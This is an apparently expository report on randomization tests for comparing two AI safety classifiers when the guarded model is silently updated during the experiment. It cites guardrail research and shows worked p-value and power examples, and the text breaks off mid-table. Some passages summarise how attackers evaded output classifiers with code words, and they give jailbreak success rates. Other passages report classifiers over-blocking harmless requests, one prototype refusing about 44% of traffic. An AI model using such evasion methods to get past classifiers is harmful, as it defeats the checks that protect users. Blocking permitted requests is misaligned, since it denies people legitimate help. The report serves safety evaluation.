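# Randomization tests of AI safety classifiers when the underlying model is updated during the experiment

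## Comparing two safety classifiers around a model that its provider can change

Companies that offer a large language model to the public often pair it with a safety classifier, a second and usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks, flags or reroutes those it classifies as harmful. A company can compare two candidate classifiers by randomly assigning each piece of live traffic to one of them. It can then use a randomization test, a statistical method that bases its conclusions only on that random assignment, to test whether the choice of classifier made any difference. The comparison becomes harder when the model behind both classifiers changes during the experiment. Many companies rent their model from a provider and reach it through an endpoint, an address on the provider's servers, and the provider can change the model at that address without telling anyone.

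### What a safety classifier does

Safety classifiers, often called guardrails, differ in what they read. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines an input guardrail as one that labels the user's query safe or unsafe, and an output guardrail as one that labels the model's answer in the context of the query. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation system that can do both, screening prompts before they reach the model and checking answers before they reach the user. It runs on the Singapore government's AI Guardian platform.

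Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, using examples generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Attackers got around this by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the request. In their final system, a probe that takes very little compute, a linear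 formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier.

The response to a positive verdict also varies. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning outright. For some cybersecurity requests, a less capable model answers instead, so the classifier's verdict partly determines which model responds.

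A classifier can err by letting harmful content through or by blocking harmless content. Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold. A stricter threshold lets less harmful content through but blocks more harmless content. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". After researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, the company made its biology safeguards intervene less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model after biology questions. It doesn't report how much harmful content the new classifier lets through, saying only that the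 classifier still generally triggers on such content.

A comparison that counts only one type of error can therefore favor a classifier that misses too much harmful content, or one that blocks too much benign content to be useful. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues resisted attackers well but refused roughly 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Comparing overall accuracy does not solve the problem either. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a set of AI moderators on seven benchmarks and found one that flagged 85% of benign content and another that missed 54% of harmful content.

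### Why both errors depend on the guarded model

A harmful answer reaches a user only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it. The rate of delivered harm is thus a product:

P(harmful answer delivered) = P(model writes a harmful answer) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model wrote it).

If an update makes the model five times as likely to write harmful answers and the classifier misses the same share of them as before, users receive harmful answers five times as often. The effects of the model and the classifier have to be measured. On a sample of attack prompts, Sharma and colleagues measured a success rate of about 16% against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction. But 16% is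 a low starting point, probably because the attackers had softened their questions to get past the safeguards. A different set of attacks, aimed at chemical-weapons information, succeeded 86% of the time against the safety-trained model without classifiers.

The second factor can also change, because an output classifier reads what the model writes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compared classifiers on answers from several models and found that their accuracy varied considerably with the model that wrote the answer. A likely reason is that some of the classifiers had been trained on answers from a single model; those trained on a more diverse set did better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) still lists changes of the answering model among the known weaknesses of such systems, and adds that different classifiers react differently to the same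 change. An update may therefore reduce one classifier's accuracy more than the other's.

Probes are the most exposed to model updates because they read the model's internals directly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, froze both probe and threshold, replaced the model with an updated one and ran the same prompts again. In the worst of 18 such comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but the scores had shifted relative to the fixed threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) similarly warns that any update can silently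 invalidate classifiers trained on a model's internal representations.

A separate classifier that reads only the text of the request is the design that depends least on the underlying model. Its verdict on the opening message of a conversation is the same before and after an update. But the harm done by the requests it misses depends on how the model answers them, and from the second message onward the conversation includes text written by the model.

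### Four ways to compare two classifiers

The easiest way to compare two classifiers is to run both on a fixed test set. Sharma and colleagues built a collection of attacks unlike those in the training data, and found that the guarded system refused over 95% of them, against 14% without classifiers. Both systems receive the same prompts, and anyone with the collection can repeat the test. However, the experimenter chooses the prompts, and real users send a different mix. The result is also specific to the model that was running on the day of the test.

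A company can instead switch from the old classifier to the new one and compare the error rates before and after, but the comparison then attributes everything else that changed in the meantime to the classifier. The best-known production figures for Anthropic's classifiers have this weakness. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries dropped by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first number is the increase in refusals when Sharma and colleagues added classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is a net change of about 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The second number is the share of queries flagged in traffic to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. The two figures differ in the model, the period, the list of forbidden topics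 and what was counted. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also includes a closer comparison, in which Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic and the new system refused 0.050%, a drop of about a third.

The guarded model also differs in one of Cunningham and colleagues' security comparisons. Paid attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older classifiers, which guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this difference in models matters much, because earlier work had shown that the classifier determines most of a system's robustness. That argument is fair when a classifier cuts successful attacks from 14% to 0.5%, but it is weaker here because the vulnerability rates differ only about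 twofold and the exchange classifier's rate is based on two vulnerabilities.

In a third approach, both classifiers score the same traffic. This can be done with a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live requests without acting on its verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their December figure this way, though for one system rather than a pair. When both classifiers run in shadow, they can be compared on every request, and a model update affects both at the same time. This works very well for counting disagreements, but it cannot show the effects of acting on a verdict. A user whose request is blocked may rephrase it, give up, or carry on with a weaker model, and a shadow deployment blocks no requests.

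Random assignment of live traffic does capture those consequences. Both classifiers handle live traffic over the same period, and each unit, which may be a request, a conversation, a user or a period of time, is randomly assigned to one of them. The units assigned to classifier A form arm A, and those assigned to classifier B form arm B. This design is less precise because each unit reveals the result under only one classifier, and the company must expose some users to whichever classifier turns out to be worse. The production figures in the two Constitutional Classifiers papers come from sampled or shadow-scored traffic, so they give a sense of the quantities involved but are not an example of this design.

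### The running example

A company sends 2,000 requests, one after another, to a model behind a single endpoint. It assigns each request, the experimental unit, to arm A or arm B by flipping a fair coin. A grader who does not know the arm records the outcome as 1 if a harmful answer reaches the user and 0 otherwise. After request 1,000 the provider updates the model, and the share of requests that end in a harmful answer rises from 2% to 10% in both arms.

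On average this gives 20 harmful answers in the first half and 100 in the second, or 6% overall. Each arm receives about 1,000 requests, roughly 500 from each half, so it should have about 60 harmful answers. Had the company run classifier A for the first 1,000 requests and classifier B for the rest, it would have seen harmful answer rates of 2% for A and 10% for B, and might well have concluded that B was five times worse. Assigning requests by coin flip prevents this by splitting each half between the two arms.

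The example uses rates much higher than those of ordinary traffic to make the arithmetic easy to follow. At the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues recorded, 2,000 queries would produce one flag, so a real trial would need far more traffic or would have to concentrate on risky requests. The example also counts only one of the two types of error. A classifier that blocked everything would score zero on that count, so a real trial would record blocked harmless requests as a second outcome.

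### Versions and silent updates

A provider can update a model in several ways. It can train the model further, which changes the weights, the billions of numbers set by training. It can edit the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. It can quantize the model, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money, with small effects on the answers. It can also change the routing, the rules that decide which of several models or machines handles a request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) list all of these in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, along with lighter models at peak hours and changes to the hardware or software that runs the model. They also mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the model on the social platform X, ran with an altered system prompt. The company behind Grok blamed two of them on rogue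 employees and one on a bad update.

A unit's "version" is the state of the served model, including its weights, system prompt and routing, when it handled the unit. In the running example, requests 1 to 1,000 share one version and the rest share another. This report defines versions by unit rather than by date because a provider may move traffic over gradually, in which case different versions can handle two requests in the same second.

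A silent update is a change that a provider makes to the model behind an endpoint without telling users. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for some months and counted 37 suspected silent updates. After such an update, the company in the example still has its 2,000 outcomes and its record of coin flips, but it does not know that a different model handled request 1,001. The classifiers can change too, and Anthropic warns users that its own may change over time.

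Suppose the company now runs its test and obtains a p-value, which is the probability of a gap between the arms at least as large as the one observed if the coin had made no difference to any request (the sharp null). Since the model changed halfway, is that p-value still valid, meaning that a test at the 5% level would wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time? If the test does reject, has the company learned that one classifier is better with the old model, with the new one, with both, or only on average over a mixture that nobody chose?

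## How a randomization test yields an exact p-value

Most statistical tests are guaranteed to be valid only under assumptions about the data, such as that the requests are independent draws from one unchanging population. A provider that replaces the model after request 1,000 can break that assumption without the company's knowledge. The guarantee of a randomization test, which the British statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935, rests instead on the company's own coin flips. The argument for this guarantee has a few steps, and an update can undermine only those that depend on the model behind the classifiers.

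### Potential outcomes and the sharp null

The units are numbered 1 to N, and the assignment is a list Z = (Z₁, …, Z_N) in which each entry is A or B. The potential outcome Yᵢ(z) is the result that unit i would show if the whole list were z. The company sees only one of these results per unit, the one for the list that the coin flips produced. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, let each potential outcome depend on the whole list rather than only on the unit's own arm. One request's outcome can therefore depend on another request's arm, which matters for some kinds of update.

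Fisher's sharp null is the hypothesis that none of this makes any difference:

Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(z′) for every unit i and every pair of lists z and z′.

This hypothesis is so strong that it rules out even a pair of classifiers that each do better on half of the requests and perform equally overall. That strength makes the test possible, because each request's observed outcome also gives its unobserved one. If request 17 went to arm A and ended in a harmful answer, then under the sharp null it would have ended in a harmful answer in arm B too.

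The test also requires an assignment mechanism, which gives the probability of every possible assignment list. Zhang and Zhao require that the experimenter know these probabilities and that the assignment be independent of the potential outcomes. A fair coin or a good random number generator meets both conditions. An engineer who moves difficult customers to the stricter classifier violates the second.

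### Holding the outcomes fixed and redrawing the assignment

Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, describe the test as a short recipe, which for two classifiers runs as follows:

1. Write down the assignment mechanism that the experiment really used.
2. Choose a statistic T that grows as the arms move apart, such as the mean of arm B minus the mean of arm A, and compute it for the observed data.
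3. Leave every outcome attached to its request, replace the observed list with another possible one, and recompute T. Do this for every possible list.
4. Add up the probabilities of the lists for which T is at least as large as the observed value. The total is the p-value.

In symbols, with Y for the observed outcomes and 1{…} equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise:

p = Σ P(Z = z) × 1{T(z, Y) ≥ T(observed list, Y)}, summed over all lists z.

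Take six requests, and suppose a grader scores the harmfulness of each result from 1 to 6. The company puts three requests in each arm, and all 20 ways of doing so are equally likely. The scores turn out to be 1, 2 and 3 in arm A and 4, 5 and 6 in arm B, so the means are 2 and 5 and the difference is 3. Under the sharp null, each request would have kept its score in the other arm, and the 20 assignments would have given these differences:

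| Mean of B minus mean of A | Number of assignments | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1 | 1/20 |
| 2.33 | 1 | 2/20 |
| 1.67 | 2 | 4/20 |
| 1.00 | 3 | 7/20 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 10/20 |
| −0.33 | 3 | 13/20 |
| −1.00 | 3 | 16/20 |
| −1.67 | 2 | 18/20 |
| −2.33 | 1 | 19/20 |
| −3.00 | 1 | 20/20 |

Only the observed assignment reaches a difference of 3, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the reverse assignment, in which arm A gets 4, 5 and 6, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

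With 20 assignments, no result can give a p-value below 0.05, so a company testing at the 1% level could never reject the null hypothesis. Hemerik and Goeman (2019) point out in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that a design with more possible assignments gives finer p-values. In their simulations with eight units, a design that always put four in each arm never detected the effect at the 1% level, whereas separate coin flips for each unit detected it 70% of the time. At the 5% level, the equal split did better, detecting the effect 97% of the time compared with 93% for the coin flips.

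The same six scores would therefore give a different p-value if the company had flipped a coin for each request, because there would be 64 possible lists. Suppose the statistic is the sum of how far each of arm B's scores lies above the overall mean of 3.5. Only the observed list reaches the observed total of 4.5, so the one-sided p-value is 1/64, about 0.016. The difference in means gives a larger p-value of 5/64, about 0.078, because five lists reach the observed difference of 3, including the one that puts only the request with score 6 in arm B. Both tests are valid if the company picks its statistic in advance, but they differ in what they can detect.

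In *Randomization Tests*, a lecture on clinical trials, Rosenberger (2020) stresses that the redraws must follow the actual assignment probabilities. One of his examples flips a fair coin until one arm is full, then sends everyone else to the other arm. If the company had used this design and the six requests had arrived in the order of their scores, the first three flips would have determined the whole list AAABBB. The list's probability would be 1/8 rather than 1/20, so the one-sided p-value would be 0.125.

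### Why the p-value is valid

Fix the outcomes Y. Under the sharp null they would have been the same for any list, so T(z, Y) changes only with z, and every list z has its own p-value p(z), as in the table. Now collect all the lists with p(z) ≤ α, where α is the chosen level, for instance 5%. If there are none, the test never rejects. Otherwise let z* be the list in the collection with the smallest statistic. Every list in the collection has a statistic of at least T(z*, Y), and so

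P(test rejects) ≤ P(T(Z, Y) ≥ T(z*, Y)) = p(z*) ≤ α.

This proof uses only the facts that the outcomes do not change with the assignment and that the assignment follows the stated mechanism. It does not require a bell curve or a minimum sample size, and the outcomes may depend on one another in any way. Zhang and Zhao emphasize that the bound holds for the particular units in the experiment, without averaging over other samples the company might have drawn.

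The test is exact in the sense that its error rate never exceeds the chosen level, but the rate can fall below it. In the six-request example, a test at the 10% level wrongly rejects in exactly 2 of 20 assignments. At the 15% level it still rejects in only 2 of 20, because the next possible p-value is 4/20. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, describe a version whose error rate equals the level because it decides borderline results at random. At the 15% level, it would reject on a difference of 1.67 if one more fair coin came up heads. They add that analysts often use the slightly conservative version without the random step.

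The proof works for any T, so the company can choose the statistic most likely to reveal the difference it cares about. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Powerful randomization tests for subgroup analysis*, require only that T can be computed from the data, and they use machine-learning models to compute it. If the company tries ten statistics and reports the smallest p-value, that smallest p-value is itself the test statistic, and the company would have to repeat the whole search for every redrawn list. Similarly, if the statistic involves a model fitted to the arm labels, the company would have to refit the model for every redraw. Zhang and Gao warn that the p-value can become invalid if the analyst fits the model only to the observed assignment and reuses it for the redraws.

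A rejection shows an effect on at least one unit, as Zhang and Gao note, but it does not identify the unit. To provide evidence against the weaker average null, the hypothesis that the two arms have equal means, the test statistic must be chosen more carefully.

### Counting with random draws

In the running example there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, a number with 603 digits. Nobody can go through them all, so the analyst draws a random sample of B lists from the assignment mechanism (B is the usual symbol and has nothing to do with arm B). If b of them give a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the Monte Carlo p-value is

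p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The added 1 stands for the observed list. Under the sharp null, this list is one more draw from the same mechanism as the other B. Without ties, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 draws, so its chance of being among the k largest is k/(B + 1). Ties only make the test more conservative. The p-value is therefore valid for any B, even 19. In *Exact testing with random permutations*, Hemerik and Goeman (2014) object to the habit of treating such tests as approximations.

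Reporting the plain proportion, b/B, as the p-value raises the false-rejection rate to (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. For 1,000 draws at the 5% level, the increase is slight, from 5% to 5.1%. For 100 draws at the 1% level, the rate nearly doubles, to 2/101. The error becomes serious when there are many tests. In one of their examples, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple testing can change a p-value of zero. A company that compares its classifiers separately on hundreds of categories of harm runs the same risk.

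More draws make the p-value less noisy. Rosenberger derives two common recommendations from the fact that each redraw either reaches the observed statistic or doesn't, which gives the proportion a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/B. This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/(4B), so 2,500 draws keep it at or below 0.0001, a typical error of one percentage point. That is too coarse for small p-values. To be within 10% of the true p-value with probability 0.99, the analyst needs about

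B = (2.576 / 0.1)² × (1 − p)/p

draws, which comes to 15,924 for a p-value of 0.04. *Using Randomization Tests to Address Disruptions in Clinical Trials* (2023) rounds this to a recommendation of 15,000. For a p-value of 0.01 the formula gives about 66,000. Rosenberger notes that 20,000 redraws take only seconds.

Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, advise choosing B so that (B + 1)α is a whole number, for instance 2,499 or 14,999 at the 5% level, which requires no extra computation. With 19 to 38 draws, the test rejects at the 5% level only if b is 0. Each draw after the 19th gives b another chance to rise, so power falls until the 39th draw raises the limit on b to 1. With larger B the effect is tiny. By their bound, going from 2,499 draws to 2,500 lowers power by less than 0.2 percentage points.

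A better reason to prefer 14,999 draws is that the guarantee of the Monte Carlo p-value is an average over experiments, and the redraws in a single experiment can mislead by chance. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, consider data for which the full count would give p = 0.06. With 1,000 draws, the analyst will report a p-value below 0.05 about 7.8% of the time. With 2,499 draws the chance is between 1% and 2%, and with 14,999 it is negligible. An analyst could exploit this noise by rerunning the program with new random seeds until the result looks good, so the company should fix the seed and the number of draws beforehand.

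In the running example, we can check the program against an exact calculation. Of the 2,000 requests, 120 ended in a harmful answer. Suppose that 72 of these were in arm B and 48 in arm A, and that the statistic is the number in arm B. Under the sharp null, the same 120 requests would have ended in harmful answers however the coin landed, and each had an even chance of being assigned to arm B. The one-sided p-value is therefore the probability of at least 72 heads in 120 fair flips, about 0.018, and the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.036. The program's Monte Carlo estimate should be close to the exact value.

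### Randomization tests and permutation tests

Many textbooks and software packages would call the six-request calculation a permutation test because it shuffles the arm labels. A permutation test in the strict sense has a different basis, exchangeability, which is the assumption that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. Hemerik and Goeman illustrate it with Fisher's thought experiment about the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Nobody assigned these men a nationality at random, so shuffling the labels makes sense only if the researcher sampled both groups at random and if, under the null hypothesis, both populations have the same distribution of heights.

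Suppose the company had not randomized, and had sent the first three requests to classifier A and the next three to classifier B. If the scores came out as 1 to 6 in order, shuffling the labels would still give 1/20. But if the provider had updated the model after the third request, two identical classifiers could easily have produced the same scores. The update would make the requests non-exchangeable, so 1/20 would not be a valid p-value. With a random split, the order AAABBB has a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, whatever happens after the third request.

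Zhang and Zhao make the same point with pairs. In one study, a researcher pairs similar units and randomizes within each pair. In another, the researcher matches units that have already received different treatments. Swapping labels within pairs gives the same p-value in both studies, but in the second the researcher has to assume that the matched units are alike in every relevant way, and someone may later discover a difference. They propose calling any such test without a physical act of randomization a "quasi-randomization test".

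Zhang and Zhao also show how much the choice can matter. In an Australian trial, researchers withdrew weekend physiotherapy and similar services from six hospital wards, one ward a month, and randomized only the order of the wards, out of 720 possible orders. Redrawing the order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the plain difference in patients' length of stay. Shuffling the months in which patients arrived, or the wards they stayed in, gave p-values that round to 0.0000, although the researchers had randomized neither. Those p-values overstated the evidence in the plain comparison, because the wards had different specialties and stays were getting longer over the course of the trial anyway. There probably was still an effect, since the randomization test gave 0.0042 when Zhang and Zhao adjusted the statistic for the ward.

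Statisticians use the term "randomization test" inconsistently. Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, traces the name to 1937 and finds that statisticians coined "permutation test" in the early 1950s, partly to have a word for tests without experimental randomization. The two terms had nearly settled into separate meanings by the 1970s, but in recent decades many authors, including Ritzwoller and colleagues, have again used "randomization test" for both kinds of test. Ritzwoller and colleagues require that certain transformations of the data leave its distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis, and they caution that only a limited range of problems meets this condition. The condition holds when a company randomized the assignment itself and tests the sharp null.

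The distinction also determines which redraws are valid. A permutation test needs a set of shuffles that forms a group, so, among other things, two permitted shuffles in a row must amount to a single permitted shuffle. Hemerik and Goeman cite genetics studies that broke this rule by using only shuffles that swapped exactly half of each study arm into the other, which tends to produce far too many false rejections. A randomization test doesn't have this requirement. If the company keeps drawing lists before the experiment until the arms are of similar size, it can still run a valid test by applying the same rule to every redraw.

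Shuffling arm labels freely can give a wrong p-value when requests have different assignment probabilities. Suppose that 1,000 risky requests each have an 80% chance of going to arm B, and 1,000 ordinary requests each have a 20% chance. The classifiers are identical, and harmful answers follow 10% of the risky requests and 1% of the ordinary ones. On average, arm B then has 82 harmful answers in 1,000 requests and arm A has 28. An analyst who shuffled the labels freely would compare this gap of 5.4 percentage points with a distribution centered on zero, and would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis even though it is true. Branson and Bind's test redraws each request's arm using that request's own assignment probability, so the redrawn gaps correctly center on 5.4 points. The company therefore has to record the assignment probabilities as well as the arm labels.

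### When the model samples its answers

So far we have treated each potential outcome as a fixed number. But language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same request can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer under either classifier. If the company ran it once in each arm, the two results would differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Taken literally, the sharp null would be false even for two classifiers that give every request the same chance of a harmful answer.

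The remedy is to state the null in terms of probabilities. Hemerik and Goeman write it as "Y is independent of W", with W for the assignment; in the notation used here,

P(Y = y | Z = z) = P(Y = y) for every set of outcomes y and every list z.

For sampled answers, "no outcome would differ" means that the assignment does not change the probabilities of the outcomes. Only the first line of the proof changes: we now condition on the outcomes Y that the model produces. Because Y and the assignment Z are independent, Z still follows the assignment mechanism after this conditioning. The earlier argument then bounds the chance of rejection by α for these outcomes. Since the bound holds for every possible Y, it also holds on average over all Y.

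In the running example, the sampling might have produced 97 or 131 harmful answers instead of 120. Given any total, each harmful answer would still have had an even chance of being in arm B, and the same calculation applies with the new total.

Fisher's best-known example already had random outcomes, namely a colleague's guesses. She claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. There are 70 possible orders, so if she cannot tell the difference, her chance of a perfect score is 1/70, which is the p-value for that score. As Hemerik and Goeman explain, she may guess in any way she likes, even with a strong preference for certain patterns, and the probability stays at 1/70 because it comes from the random order of the cups. In a test of a language model, the model's answers correspond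 to her guesses.

Zhang and Zhao reach the same result differently. They separate the randomness in the potential outcomes from the randomness that the experimenter introduces through the assignment and any that the analyst adds. Their test conditions on the potential outcomes and uses only the randomness from the experimenter and the analyst. One can think of the random numbers that the model will use as part of the request before it arrives. Given those numbers, the potential outcomes are fixed, and the literal version of the sharp null applies again as a special case of independence.

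The independence has to hold for all outcomes jointly. *Using Randomization Tests to Address Disruptions in Clinical Trials* states the null separately for each participant, as independence between that person's outcome and treatment. This is enough if the system samples every answer separately and each outcome depends only on its own arm, but not if, say, each arm stores its answers and reuses them for repeated requests. Suppose an experiment has 20 identical requests, each with a 10% chance of a harmful answer in either arm. All the requests in an arm share one sampled answer, so in about 18% of experiments one arm's answers are all harmful and the other's are all harmless. The test then rejects, although the arm makes no difference to any single request's chance of a harmful answer.

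Grading is also part of the outcome, so a human or automated grader can be inconsistent, or grow stricter over the weeks, without invalidating the test. But a grader who knows the arm and expects classifier B to do better can create a dependence between Y and Z that the classifiers did not cause, and the test may detect it. The grader in the running example therefore does not know the arm.

The proof makes no other assumptions about the outcomes. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2025) contrasts two ways of analyzing an experiment. One treats the units as independent draws from a vast population, and the other treats them as fixed and only the assignment as random. The proof requires neither assumption about the units. It still holds if one user sends 300 of the 2,000 requests and the model is far more likely to produce harmful answers to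 some requests than to others. The company does not have to know the distribution of the outcomes.

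## An update that reaches both arms alike

In the running example, the provider replaces the model after request 1,000, and the new model answers every later request, whichever classifier handles it. The company's coin flips don't influence the provider. Under these two conditions, the randomization test stays valid even if the company doesn't correct for the update or know about it.

Let Vᵢ(z) be the version that would handle request i if the assignment list were z. The update is common to both arms if

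Vᵢ(z) = Vᵢ(z′) for every request i and every pair of lists z and z′.

If the update reaches both arms at once, request 1,001 would have gone to the new model whichever arm it was assigned to. The model version is therefore a fixed feature of the request, like its arrival time or language, and any effect of the new model on the outcome is already part of Yᵢ. The proof of validity relied only on the sharp null and the known assignment mechanism, so the share of harmful answers can rise from 2% in the morning to 10% in the afternoon, or jump every hour, without changing the bound on false rejections. If the model samples its answers, the update changes the outcome probabilities but leaves the outcomes independent of the assignment, which is enough for that form of the argument.

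The earlier p-value of 0.018 came from counting heads in 120 fair coin flips, one for each harmful answer. It would have been the same if all 120 harmful answers had come after the update.

A provider may also move traffic to the new model machine by machine, so both versions answer requests in the same minute. The condition still holds if the routing does not depend on the arm. Statisticians made the same argument about clinical trials that COVID-19 interrupted. *Guidance Provided on the Role of Randomization Tests*, a summary of a 2020 meeting at the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, describes randomization-based inference as valid even when the independence or exchangeability of the responses is in doubt. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (2021) gives the main exception, a trial in which one participant's outcome depends on which treatments earlier participants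 received. An update the provider makes because of events in one arm would be such an exception.

### Comparing before with after

A company that ran classifier A for the first 1,000 requests and classifier B for the rest does not have this protection. If it shuffled the labels as though it had flipped a coin for each request, it would get a p-value below one in a trillion even if the two classifiers were identical.

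If the company had at least flipped one coin to decide which classifier went first, there would be two possible lists. The one-sided p-value would then be valid, but it could never be below 1/2, so the experiment would be useless for detecting a difference between the classifiers.

The before-and-after comparison closely resembles medicine's use of historical controls, in which researchers compare new patients on a new treatment with past patients. Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, notes that researchers can match the two groups on many characteristics but never on the era of treatment. He suggests treating such a comparison more like a trial that allocates whole clusters of patients than like an ordinary trial that is unbalanced. By that reasoning, the before-and-after comparison has two clusters, one per arm, however many requests each contains.

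### What the update costs in power

A valid test can still be bad at finding real differences. Its power is the probability that it rejects when a difference exists, and a common update can lower it. Take eight requests, four before an update and four after, with a harmfulness score for each:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
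| Arm | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |

The scores after the update are 10 points higher than those before it. Arm B has the two highest scores in each half, and its mean is 8.5, compared with 6.5 for arm A.

The p-value depends on how the company assigned the requests. If it put two requests in each arm within each half, there were 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely lists. Only the observed list gives a difference of at least 2, so the one-sided p-value is 1/36, or 0.028. If it picked any four of the eight requests for arm B, there were 70 equally likely lists. The observed list and all 17 lists that put three or four of the late requests in arm B give a difference of at least 2, so the p-value is 18/70, or 0.257. Both p-values are valid. Under the second design, arm B could easily have received by chance most of the high scores that the update produced, so a difference of 2 is unremarkable.

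A short derivation shows how large the effect is in general. Suppose the outcomes have variance σ² within each half, and the update adds θ to every outcome in the second half. The average of the first half then lies θ/2 below the overall mean and that of the second half θ/2 above it, so the shift adds (θ/2)² = θ²/4 to the variance of the outcomes. With N requests split equally between the arms at random, the difference in means has a variance of about

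(4/N) × (σ² + θ²/4).

The company can stratify by comparing the arms within each half and averaging the two differences. θ then cancels, and the variance is 4σ²/N. Stratifying works best when the company has also balanced the arms within each half by blocking. In the eight-request example, σ² is 1.25 and θ²/4 is 25, so the update accounts for 95% of the unstratified variance.

The shift has a much smaller effect in the running example. The harm rate rises by 0.08, so θ²/4 is 0.0016, while the variance within the halves averages 0.0548. The shift therefore adds about 3% to the variance, which the company could offset with 3% more requests. Outcomes also vary more under the new model, because a rate of 10% has a larger variance than a rate of 2%, and stratifying does not remove this increase. An update to both arms greatly increases the number of requests needed mainly when the outcome is a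 graded score and the update moves it by more than its ordinary spread.

Rosenberger measured the loss for a gradual drift instead of a jump. He simulated trials of 50 patients in which the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the treatment raised outcomes by 1, and the outcomes of both arms drifted upward from −2 to 2 over the trial. Without the drift, the randomization test had a power of 0.87 with separate coin flips and 0.93 with the other three designs below. With the drift, he found:

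| How the trial assigned patients | Randomization test: false rejections | Randomization test: power | t-test: false rejections | t-test: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for each patient | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Half the patients to each arm, at random | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Coin flips until one arm is full | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Equal numbers within small blocks | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

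The randomization test kept its false-positive rate at the intended level in every row, but its power depended heavily on the design. The same variance argument predicts a power of about 0.64 for the second row, close to the simulated 0.61. The t-test, the standard comparison of two means, produced too many false positives in the third row because that design sends the last patients to a single arm, where the drift looks like a treatment effect. In the fourth row it hardly ever rejected a true null. Blocking had removed most of the drift from the comparison, but the t-test's noise estimate still included it, so the t-test had about a quarter less power than the randomization test.

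### When the company changes the split between the arms

The most dangerous mistake with a common update is to shuffle the labels as if the split between the arms had stayed constant. Companies often introduce a new classifier gradually. Suppose this one assigns half of the first 1,000 requests to arm B and 90% of the last 1,000, and the provider updates the model at the same point. The classifiers are identical, and the counts match their expected values:

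| | Arm A: requests | Arm A: harmful answers | Arm B: requests | Arm B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 500 | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| After the update | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 |
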